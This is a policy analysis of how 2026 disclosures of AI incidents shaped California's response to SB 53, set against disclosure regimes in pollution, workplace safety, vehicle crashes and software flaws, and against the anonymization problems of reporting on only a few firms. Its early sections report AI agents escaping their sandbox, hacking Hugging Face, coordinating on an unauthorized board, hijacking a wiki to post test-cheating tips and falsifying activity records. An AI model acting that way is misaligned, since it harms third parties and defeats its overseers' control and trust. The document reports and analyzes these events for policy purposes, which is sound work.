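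The committees might have held a hearing anyway. Their paper begins with an Anthropic model that alarmed people in April by finding serious flaws in widely used software, and it says the OpenAI incident intensified those concerns. None of the hearing's three stated aims mentions incident reporting. The disclosures had a clearer effect on what legislators asked about, though reporters also contributed. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and that a report to the state would not have been public.

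At the hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho's (2026) Mission Local article, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

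A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's limits, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all of their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That is reasonable for the ordinary break-ins that any company suffers, since an office that had to review each one might miss the few that matter. But in OpenAI's case, its own models had attacked another company, which is much closer to the loss of control that SB 53 was written to address. Newsom's office, by contrast, told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

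Snow also answered before the most detailed evidence came out. Later that month, outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified parts of their activity records. That finding is relevant to SB 53's deception clause, though the incident might still not have met the clause's catastrophic-risk requirement. Cal OES has not publicly explained how it applied the clause.

On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced a program to help state agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure defend themselves against cyberattacks. He was still treating the matter mainly as one of defense, and did not order a review of the reporting law until more than five weeks later.

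### A report on OpenAI's terms

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published a separate 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). This was the closest thing to an NTSB docket that the public got that summer. The investigators had copies of over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. They had far too little time to read it all, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents and read only a small number of excerpts themselves. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

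But OpenAI limited what the investigators could look into. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' first unauthorized messages in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, and ruled out examining how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well OpenAI had investigated it.

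Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice, giving them more data each time. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

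METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this concern had influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB does not have this problem, because an airline that helps investigate its own crash cannot choose the agency's questions or keep it out of the next investigation.

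Legislators would probably have most wanted to know what OpenAI knew in May and why it carried on, but the terms excluded that question. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to a crash investigation in which someone had already destroyed the wreckage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

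The analysis came out too late for the August hearing, but lawmakers were still paying attention. In early September Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. They called the agents' behavior a "warning shot", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). OpenAI had used the same phrase in its August 26 account, but it is common in AI safety circles, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the lawmakers took it from that account.

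### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

On September 4 Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website that spring and used it as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* drew on new research by outsiders and on two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI officials had known about the takeover for weeks. The agents had first managed to write on the site, a little-used programming wiki, on May 24, according to tbreak. They then made more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests.

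OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. It said the episode was similar to others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for what to disclose. That is a fair description of the rules, and the agents did far less damage to the wiki than to Hugging Face. But Casar and another member of Congress, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI after the July break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said OpenAI had refused to answer. Ryan, who like Casar was in the minority party, now promised hearings if the Democrats won the House.

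A few days later, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 more sites that the agents had used between May and July, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. The researchers were able to discover this activity because the agents had left traces on public websites. Outsiders could not have discovered a similar incident on a private network this way.

The wiki incident also shows what a confidential reporting channel with broader rules might have done. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. On September 7, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported this one, but would not say when. If the report came before September 4, a regulator knew about the incident before the public did, and the confidential report produced no visible political response. If it came afterwards, it may have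 been a response to press coverage. Either way, Californians learned about the incident from Reuters and the researchers.

### Newsom's order

On September 18, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*. In its opening clauses he cited "revelations" about apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and about AI agents that had defeated their developers' controls and hacked other companies, "in some instances undetected for months". He told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to state law by November 16.

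One of the four changes he asked it to consider was a broader definition of a critical safety incident, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This is about as clear a case of agenda setting as an official act can be, because the order refers to the disclosures and the proposed change would bring those same incidents under the law. SB 53 had not scheduled a review of the definition, and the order came only 39 days after Cal OES told the Assembly that the OpenAI incident did not meet it.

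The order also shows signs of drawing on the later evidence. Newsom described agents as working "at times independently and at times collectively". OpenAI had not mentioned in its July statement that its agents worked together. It first disclosed this at a security conference on August 5, and the August 26 reports documented it at length.

The agency's recommendations appeared on November 18 and included expanded incident reporting. By then the state was counting "dozens of recent incidents", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), which is based on the governor's announcement. An annual report is supposed to supply this kind of rough indicator, but this figure came from company statements, researchers and the press.

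### How late each disclosure came

The table counts each delay from the first day of the incident. The last column lists what officials did after a disclosure, whether or not the disclosure prompted them to do it.

| Published | Incident | Delay | Published by | Developer named? | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face break-in | 7 days | The victim | No, still unknown | No known political response before July 21 |
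| July 21 | Hugging Face break-in | 12 days | OpenAI | Yes | House subcommittee sought a briefing; attorneys general told OpenAI to keep records; Assembly committees used the statement |
| July 30 | Three break-ins by Claude models | Up to 3 or 4 months | Anthropic | Yes, but not the victims | Assembly committees used the statement |
| August 4 | Agents' deception in British tests | 9 days | UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No known act in California |
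| August 26 | Hugging Face break-in, in detail | 48 days | OpenAI; METR and Redwood | Yes | Three state legislators called for a safety pact |
| September 4 | German wiki | 103 days | Outside researchers and Reuters | Yes | Ryan promised hearings; Newsom signed his order two weeks later |

Delay did not prevent a response. Anthropic's oldest incident was at least three months old when the company published it, and so was the wiki incident when the outside researchers and Reuters made it public. The delay may have strengthened the response in both cases, because people were alarmed that nobody had noticed the break-ins and that OpenAI had kept quiet about the wiki. Newsom's phrase "undetected for months" suggests that the delay had become part of the complaint.

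A scheduled delay might not work as well, because nobody has been caught hiding anything when the NTSB opens a docket after a year or Cal OES publishes a total on January 1. The later disclosures also came while people were already arguing about AI agents, so readers already thought the subject mattered. If the wiki incident had come out alone in a quiet year, it might have remained a story about vandalism on an obscure website.

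### What an annual report could have added

California's first annual report will probably leave out all of these incidents, unless Cal OES adds a note on why they did not qualify. If the law had covered them, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by early August, and Cal OES could have passed that report to the governor and the Legislature confidentially. The public would have had to wait until January 1, 2027, 176 days after the break-in began and 222 days after the agents' first successful edit of the wiki. The hearing, the order, the recommendations and Bauer-Kahan's bill would all have come before the public report, if they had happened at all.

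Cal OES's total would have depended on what it chose to count. Anthropic found three incidents in six test runs. For the British tests, Liu and Gold reported 10 runs in which agents took unsanctioned action, while the Institute for Security and Technology counted 17 actions and the AI Incident Database 19. A total of five could cover Hugging Face, Anthropic's three cases and the wiki, but a legislator could not tell from it that 700 agents had acted together in one of the five incidents.

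### Other explanations for the order

In the two weeks before Newsom signed the order, he faced other pressures besides the disclosures. On September 8 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues soon agreed. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several industry leaders endorsed this. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) links the order to growing public alarm and mentions the resignation and the call for a slowdown alongside the hacks.

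These events probably help explain why he acted in mid-September rather than in August, but they do less to explain what he asked for. The resignation had nothing to do with incident reporting, and the order contains no measure to slow AI development. A power to limit AI systems that design their own successors appeared only in the November recommendations. His request to redefine reportable incidents follows directly from the gap that reporters and legislators had been discussing since July.

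The resignation and the slowdown call were also not fully independent of the incidents. Newsom wrote in the order that the revelations had prompted some company leaders to call for slower development and stricter rules. This is not proof, because politicians choose the reasons they put in such documents, but the sequence of events is consistent with his account. OpenAI's own change of position certainly came first. On August 22, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted SB 53 amended "to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company had opposed the law a year earlier. Newsom therefore faced less resistance from industry than he had in 2025.

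The number of disclosures may also have mattered more than any one of them. After July 21 an official could treat the OpenAI incident as one company's mistake, but that was much harder after Anthropic, the British institute and later Meta had reported incidents of their own. This fits the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which policy windows open as experience with a problem builds up. The buildup also makes it impossible to tell how much a single disclosure, such as the wiki story, would have achieved by itself.

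Two of the remedies Newsom asked about, outside auditors and a way to shut models down in an emergency, had already been in SB 1047, the Wiener bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In Kingdon's terms, these policies already existed as proposals, and the incidents opened a policy window for them. Newsom also had a political reason to act, since he was presenting California as an alternative to President Trump's approach, and he released the November recommendations in Washington.

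Officials may also have learned about the incidents privately. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. Such contacts could have influenced Newsom without leaving a public trace. But the background paper and the order rely on public accounts of the incidents, which companies, reporters and researchers produced outside California's incident reporting system.

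## Does late release weaken a report that keeps its names?

Several of the AI disclosures that drew a political response in 2026 came months after the incident, but they named the developer. California's annual total will be late and will name nobody, so if it has no effect, either the delay or the missing names could be the reason. Studies of other releases that named companies suggest that a delay of a year or more does limited damage to a report's influence when nobody had the information before, and that removing names or details probably does more. But most of this evidence is about how companies reacted, and much less is about lawmakers.

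### Old pollution figures that were still news

The Toxics Release Inventory lists the toxic chemicals that individual American factories release or ship away as waste. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first edition in June 1989 with figures for 1987, so the emissions in it were roughly one and a half to two and a half years old.

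Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested whether these figures were news to journalists and investors, and found that they were news to both. The more pollution a company reported, the more likely print journalists were to write about it. To measure the effect on investors, Hamilton used an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of the news with the return that the market's movement would predict:

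abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's actual return, M is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share has moved with the market in the past. Take a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2. If the market rises 0.5 percent, the share should rise 0.6 percent. If the share rises only 0.2 percent, its abnormal return is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 percent, which costs the owners of a $1 billion company $4 million. Hamilton found an average loss of $4.1 million per company on the day of the release.

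That is a small sum for a large chemical manufacturer, but investors would not have reacted if they had learned nothing from the figures. The figures were old, but no earlier ones existed. People living near a plant could see its chimney but didn't know what came out of it or how much. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland quote a campaigner who agreed that everyone knew the plants polluted but said "it is news to the extent that they are polluting". They studied a group of heavily polluting industries that the EPA added to the inventory in 1998 and whose data became public in 2000. Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution after that release, even though it was also late.

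Companies seem to have responded as well. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most when the first figures came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. The share price may not have been the reason. A company with surprisingly high emissions probably has more cheap ways to reduce them and more to fear from regulators and neighbors. Companies also report their own emissions, so some of the reductions may have been changes in how they measured or classified their waste. Bui, in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, questioned whether publication had caused the fall in emissions at all.

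Local newspapers may be part of the explanation. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants in the inventory between 1998 and 2009 and found that plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. In Campa's model, a company cuts emissions because it expects coverage that could drive away customers. This pressure works even if the figures are a year old, but not if they leave out the company's name.

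None of these studies measured hearings or bills. Share prices may even have fallen partly because investors expected Congress to regulate the worst polluters. In March 1989, three months before the full release, Representative Henry Waxman released an early national total for toxic air emissions from the same data while pressing for the stricter controls that became part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. He had been working on the problem for years, so the figures supported an existing campaign rather than starting one. Bui also notes that the inventory's apparent success contributed to broader right-to-know laws in the states, which would mean it helped put disclosure itself on legislators' agendas.

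### One employer's fine and its neighbors

The best causal evidence on naming companies comes from workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces and fines employers for violations. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release for any fine of at least $40,000 in seven regions and $45,000 in the other three. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used these cutoffs to estimate the effect of the publicity.

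In most regions, OSHA issued a press release about an employer fined $41,000 but not about one fined $39,000, though the first was probably not much more dangerous. Johnson used a regression discontinuity design, comparing what happened at nearby workplaces after fines just above and just below the cutoff. This design fails if employers can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on, but OSHA had told only its own staff about the cutoffs, so employers could not have known to bargain a fine down to $39,900.

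After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers, or about 1.7 fewer per workplace. Serious accidents also triggered fewer inspections, so safety improved as well as compliance. By comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release, a figure the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) repeats. But a draft of the same study (Johnson 2017) gave the number as "at least 40", with the same 73 percent reduction in violations. The reduction is therefore better established than the number of inspections needed to match it.

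The effect appeared only where labor unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, and employers making improvements to avoid those demands. An anonymous total is unlikely to work this way, because a national count of fines is much less useful to a worker at a poultry plant than news of a fine at a nearby plant, and managers have no publicity to fear if they know OSHA will never publish names.

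Johnson did not test whether speed mattered. In one case, OSHA inspected a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, in January 2009 and announced a fine of $73,275 on April 16. The local newspaper carried the story that day. The public learned of the violations about three months late, and Johnson compared publicity after such a delay with no publicity. Hamilton also had no group of companies whose figures came out promptly. Both studies found that late information with names can change behavior, but neither shows how much more an early release would have changed it.

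Johnson also did not look for an effect on legislatures. Naming companies might even reduce the pressure for a new law if it makes workplaces safer, because lawmakers would have fewer accidents to respond to.

### Crash reports without the story

Since 2021 NHTSA, the vehicle-safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The requirement covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the company's name, the vehicle model and the month of the crash.

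But NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets a company ask the agency to withhold three things as confidential business information: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency keeps this material secret until its chief counsel rules on the request. A company can therefore delay publication of these details until the ruling just by claiming they are confidential.

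The 2025 version of the order, which took effect that June, also loosened the reporting requirements. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one. Consumer Reports pointed out that a driver-assistance crash in which the car was towed no longer has to be reported unless it also involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA said it would keep the order in this form for now and planned to turn it into a permanent regulation. It called the order an early-warning mechanism and declined to collect the mileage data needed to compare companies' crash rates.

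According to Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026), Tesla files about 85 percent of the driver-assistance reports and has withheld the narrative in 99.9 percent of its own. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla's large share does not show that its cars are more dangerous, since its customers probably drive far more miles with these systems on, and its cars send back data that other companies may never receive. Ford, for example, learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later and of another after a month, when the NTSB contacted it, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

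Lambert and colleagues at the news site Electrek recover some of the missing stories by matching the published reports to local news. The reports still give the city, the car, the road, the speed before the crash and the time, which the reporters convert to local time before looking for a matching fatal crash. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had not connected with the system. That was a record despite the narrower rules, though more people were probably using the system. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three.

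These reporters could do this because NHTSA had published names, places and times. The two-month delay didn't stop them, because the local news stories were still online. But they could establish only that the system was on, not what it did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two of the fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes, and that Tesla had withheld the explanation.

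In May 2026 Tesla released the previously withheld narratives of all 17 crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, the oldest from July 2025. In seven, another road user had hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In two others, a remote operator had taken over a stuck car and driven it into a fence or a construction barricade. For months, critics had known Tesla's name and the number of crashes, but they hadn't known that other drivers were at fault in many of them. Publishing the name without the narratives had made Tesla look worse than it needed to and had hidden a problem with remote operators.

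NHTSA has put the reports to more official use than anyone else. In October 2025 it opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system, was running red lights and entering oncoming lanes. According to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), 11 of the 14 crashes it had identified came from crash reports under the order and media reports, while most of the incidents without a crash came from owners' complaints. NHTSA could read the narratives that Tesla had withheld from the public, so it could have opened the same investigation even if it had published nothing. Publicity may have helped only through the media reports.

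Publication cannot make up for late filing. NHTSA has been auditing Tesla over reports filed "several months or more" after the crashes, according to Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla*.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the gaps in the data. In 2023 Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told a House subcommittee that the published narratives were heavily redacted, as Torque News recounted. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). The phrase overstates the secrecy, since Electrek was matching crashes using the details that remained. The senators also wanted companies to report mileage and dangerous incidents that did not end in a crash. But a Reuters investigation of Tesla's safety claims, based partly on interviews with former employees,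 prompted the letter, and a letter is a smaller step than a hearing or a bill.

### The fight over bird strikes

In March 2009 the FAA proposed to keep names out of its bird-strike database by withholding the records that would let people compare airports and airlines. It already published national totals. The FAA had collected the reports since 1990, mostly from airlines, pilots and airports that sent them voluntarily. Public interest in the database had jumped that January, after a US Airways jet lost power in both engines after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River.

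The FAA argued that airports might stop reporting strikes if they expected bad publicity, and that the data would mislead readers because a careful airport that reports every strike looks worse than a careless one. Counts of Tesla crashes have this second problem too. Journalists, the NTSB and most public commenters opposed the FAA's plan to withhold the data. In April, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood overruled the FAA, and the database went online within days.

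Reports to the FAA rose from about 7,500 in 2008 to more than 11,000 in 2013, despite fears that publicity would reduce them. The Hudson landing probably encouraged people to report, so the rise does not prove that publicity is harmless, but any deterrent effect must have been smaller than the effect of increased interest.

The dispute did lead to an official act on access to the data, but not on birds. The FAA kept strike reporting voluntary, and Congress did not overrule it. The Hudson landing and the attempt to hide the records together made them newsworthy, though some were almost two decades old by then. The national totals had attracted far less attention. The affair may also have made other agencies more open. When the NTSB began putting all its public dockets online that June, AVweb's *NTSB Widens Public Access To Crash Investigation Info* noted that the change closely followed the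 FAA's "contortions".

### Publishing software flaws on a deadline

Security researchers have tried to use delay to get flaws fixed. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company responsible for it before telling the public, because publishing at once could help attackers. But a company that expects the researcher to stay silent indefinitely has little reason to hurry, so many researchers set a date on which they will publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse for such reports at Carnegie Mellon University, normally waits 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days.

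Publication does speed up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. For example, a company with a 2 percent chance of releasing a fix on any day has an even chance of releasing it within about five weeks. At 5 percent a day, that falls to about two weeks.

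The deadline is meant to make companies fix flaws before publication, and the evidence that it does is weaker. Ryan Schoen of Project Zero reported in 2022 that companies had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had sent them under the 90-day rule from 2019 to 2021. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Companies may have become faster for other reasons, such as automatic updates, and Project Zero had no comparison group without a deadline. Still, most companies finished well before the deadline, as one would expect if they took it seriously.

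In January 2015 Google published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google had put customers at risk to keep to its own deadline. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have a fix scheduled. The complaint was reasonable, but if researchers delay publication whenever a company asks, the company has no real deadline.

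Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product it affects and when the 90 days end, while withholding the technical details. A safety regulator could similarly name a company as soon as it reports an incident and publish the full report on a fixed date. The public would know whom to ask, and a security weakness could stay secret until the company had repaired it.

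### Who can postpone the date

Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, publicly traded American companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The Attorney General can postpone the disclosure by up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. A second postponement can add 30 days, and a third, for national security in extraordinary circumstances, can add 60.

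AT&T was an early case. It learned on April 19, 2024, that hackers claimed to have taken its call records, and it eventually found that the stolen records covered nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays on May 9 and June 5, and AT&T disclosed the theft on July 12, 84 days after it learned of the claim. Four days later, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company demanding answers. They were still interested despite the delay, since the notice named the company and millions of voters were among the victims.

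| Release | What starts the clock | Normal wait | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, CERT | First attempt to contact the maker | 45 days | CERT |
| Software flaw, Project Zero | Report to the maker | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Project Zero, by up to 14 days |
| Cyberattack notice | Company decides the attack is material | Four business days | Attorney General, by up to 120 days in total |
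| NTSB docket | No set event | No set limit | NTSB |

A report with a fixed release date is published unless someone with the power to stop it gives a reason. When an agency has discretion, the report stays secret until someone decides to release it, and an overworked or nervous official can avoid trouble by doing nothing. OSHA's regional offices had this discretion before 2009, and some issued almost no press releases. The FAA used its discretion to withhold bird-strike records just when the public most wanted them.

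A known release date also changes what other people can do. A company has a reason to fix the problem before then and little to gain from lobbying for more time. Reporters can prepare, and a legislative committee can schedule a hearing for the week of the release. If the date passes without a report, anyone can see that the agency is late, which isn't possible with an NTSB docket because it has no fixed release date. Letting an agency choose the date also invites suspicion about timing. If it publishes a damaging file the week after an election, it will have trouble convincing the losing side that it had a good reason, even if it did.

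Discretion over the publication date can help an investigation. An agency may need another month to interview a witness, and a date fixed in advance cannot allow for that. The SEC rule provides for discretion but limits it. The Attorney General must find a specific danger before disclosure can be postponed, and each postponement expires unless officials renew it.

A report can still come late if the event that starts its deadline can be delayed. The SEC's deadline starts when a company decides that an attack is material. The SEC tells companies to make that decision without unreasonable delay, but they still have some control over the date. California's annual report has a similar weakness at a later stage, because Cal OES has no deadline for the reviews that determine which incidents the report covers.

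## Can a report stay anonymous when only a few firms are covered?

California has to leave developers' names out of its annual report, but readers can sometimes work out a name from the remaining details. This is much easier when only a few firms could have been responsible. Removing enough detail to protect the firm may leave a description too vague to be useful to lawmakers or anyone else. Cal OES can reduce this problem by choosing carefully which details it publishes, but it probably also needs to show the full reports to legislators and a few outside researchers.

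### How re-identification works

Re-identification means finding out whom an anonymous record concerns by matching its details with other information. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes a well-known case from Massachusetts. The agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers medical data on about 135,000 employees and family members, without names but with each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney, a computer scientist, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three details alongside names, and looked up the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had his birth date. Three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, so Sweeney could tell which medical records were his.

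Each detail shrinks the set of people who fit the description. Sweeney uses the statistician Tore Dalenius's term "quasi-identifier" for the details that outsiders can match to other records. Her earlier study found that ZIP code, birth date and sex were probably enough to single out 87 percent of Americans.

Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati proposed a safeguard called k-anonymity in a 1998 paper, and Sweeney defined it formally in her 2002 paper. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifying details in it appears in at least k records. If k is 5, someone who knows a patient's details will find at least five matching records and cannot tell which is the patient's. An agency can raise k by removing details or making them coarser, for example by giving a birth year instead of a full date.

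This definition does not quite work for AI incidents. Sweeney assumes that every record concerns a different person, but one developer can report several incidents. Five records that look alike would satisfy the definition with k = 5 even if they all came from the same company. It makes more sense to count all the companies that fit a record, including those not in the dataset, which is closer to Sweeney's related standard, k-map. That count can never exceed the number of companies the law covers, whereas a hospital database can hide a patient among thousands of people.

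### Small counts and subtraction

Agencies that publish statistics often hide small counts. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US health program for older people, bars researchers who use its data from publishing any count from 1 to 10, whether of patients, admissions or services. They may publish zeros, but not anything from which a reader could calculate a hidden count.

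ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) gives an example with 2,690 patients in five age groups. If a researcher blanks out the oldest group but prints the total and the other four groups, anyone can fill in the blank:

2,690 − (1,900 + 400 + 290 + 94) = 6

The researcher has to hide a second group as well, or merge the two oldest groups into one of 100 patients.

Readers can also compare separate releases. *The Tracker*, a 1979 paper by Dorothy Denning and two co-authors, showed that when a database withholds small counts, people can work them out by requesting several large counts and comparing them. With AI incidents, the second release might come from another state, because a developer may have to report the same incident in California, New York and Illinois.

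Suppose California publishes the month of an incident, and three developers were testing new models that month. New York leaves out the month but describes the kind of test, which three developers run. Either report alone leaves three candidates. If only one developer fits both reports, a reader who realizes that they describe the same incident knows who was responsible. Sweeney recommends basing each later release on the first one, so that no later release adds more specific details. The three states could do this only if they coordinated their reports.

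### Six developers and seven incidents

In this invented example, a state's law covers six developers, which together report seven incidents in a year. If readers have no other clues and consider all six equally likely, each developer has a 1/6 chance of being the source of a given incident. If the incidents are also independent, the chance that a particular developer had at least one is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 percent, so even the total alone gives readers some reason to suspect every developer.

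The state then adds that one incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, during a type of test that only two developers run. The mention of internal use may not rule out any developer, since all six probably use their own models. But only two run the test, so the probability for each of them rises to 1/2. Each of the two also knows whether the incident was its own, so the one that wasn't responsible knows that the other was. A reporter can call both companies, and if one truthfully denies involvement, the reporter can publicly identify the other.

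If the state applied the CMS threshold instead, it would have to hide every category and the total, because seven is less than 11. The rule allows zero to be published, so readers would learn only that there were between one and ten incidents. They could not see a rise from two incidents one year to ten the next.

| What readers know | Developers that fit | Probability for each | What a legislator can do with it |
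|---|---|---|---|
| There were 1 to 10 incidents | 6 | 1/6 | Very little |
| There were seven incidents | 6 | 1/6 | Compare one year with another |
| One incident happened in a test that two developers run | 2 | 1/2 | Ask whether that test is safe |
| The same, and a news story rules out one of the two | 1 | 1 | Call the company to a hearing |

Lowering the threshold would not help much. With a minimum of five, the state could publish the total of seven incidents but could not break it down, because any split would leave at least one group with fewer than five.

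Counting incidents is also the wrong way to protect anonymity. If 11 incidents all happened in a test that only two developers run, the CMS rule would let the state publish that number, even though readers would have only two developers to suspect. A better rule would require every published detail to fit at least three developers, so that an innocent one would still have at least two others to suspect.

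### Pooling, broader descriptions and consent

The state could wait and publish combined counts for several years. At seven incidents a year, a two-year total of 14 would clear the CMS threshold. But publishing separate counts for the four kinds of incident in SB 53 would require at least 11 of each, or 44 in total, which would take more than six years even if they were evenly divided. Combining years also doesn't increase the number of developers that could have had an incident. The periods must not overlap, because a reader who has a total of 14 for two years and 20 for three can subtract to find that there were six in the third year.

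Broader descriptions make a developer harder to identify. If the state writes "a test" instead of naming the type, the description fits all six developers again. The state can also favor details that outsiders can't look up. Reporters can find out which developers run a particular test, but they usually can't know how many days a developer took to notice an incident, or whether an employee, an automated monitor or the victim noticed it first. Those details may also be more useful for writing laws. A legislator who reads that victims discovered four of the seven incidents has a reason to propose stricter monitoring, even without knowing which developers were involved.

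This is probably the best approach for the public report, but it has two weaknesses. Once the press has covered an incident, readers can match almost any detail to it, and Sweeney concedes that a data publisher cannot always know what readers already know. Cal OES might also lack the information, since the reporting form in SB 53 has no question about how or when the developer discovered the incident.

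The state could also name developers that agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic announced several of their own incidents in 2026 and would lose little if the state repeated what they had already said. But SB 53 calls for anonymized information, so the Legislature might have to change the law first. Naming only the developers that agree would also make the others easier to identify. If five of the six developers agree to be named whenever they have an incident, readers will know that any unnamed incident belongs to the sixth.

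### NASA's survey of airline pilots

NASA could protect its sources far more easily than California will be able to, and it still removed so much information that its data lost most of their value. Between April 2001 and December 2004, it collected 26,170 survey responses from airline pilots and 4,981 from other pilots (NASA, 2008). Interviewers asked them by telephone how often they had recently experienced events such as bird strikes. The survey was separate from NASA's voluntary incident reporting system and was meant to measure how common such events were and whether they were becoming more frequent.

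NASA ended the survey without publishing the results. The Associated Press tried for more than a year to obtain them. NASA refused, mainly because it had promised pilots confidentiality, but it also wrote that a release could affect "the commercial welfare of the air carriers", as SpaceNews reported. On October 22, 2007, the Associated Press made the refusal public. It also reported a leaked finding that runway incursions, bird strikes and near-collisions in the air were at least twice as common in the pilots' answers as in the government's other records, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009).

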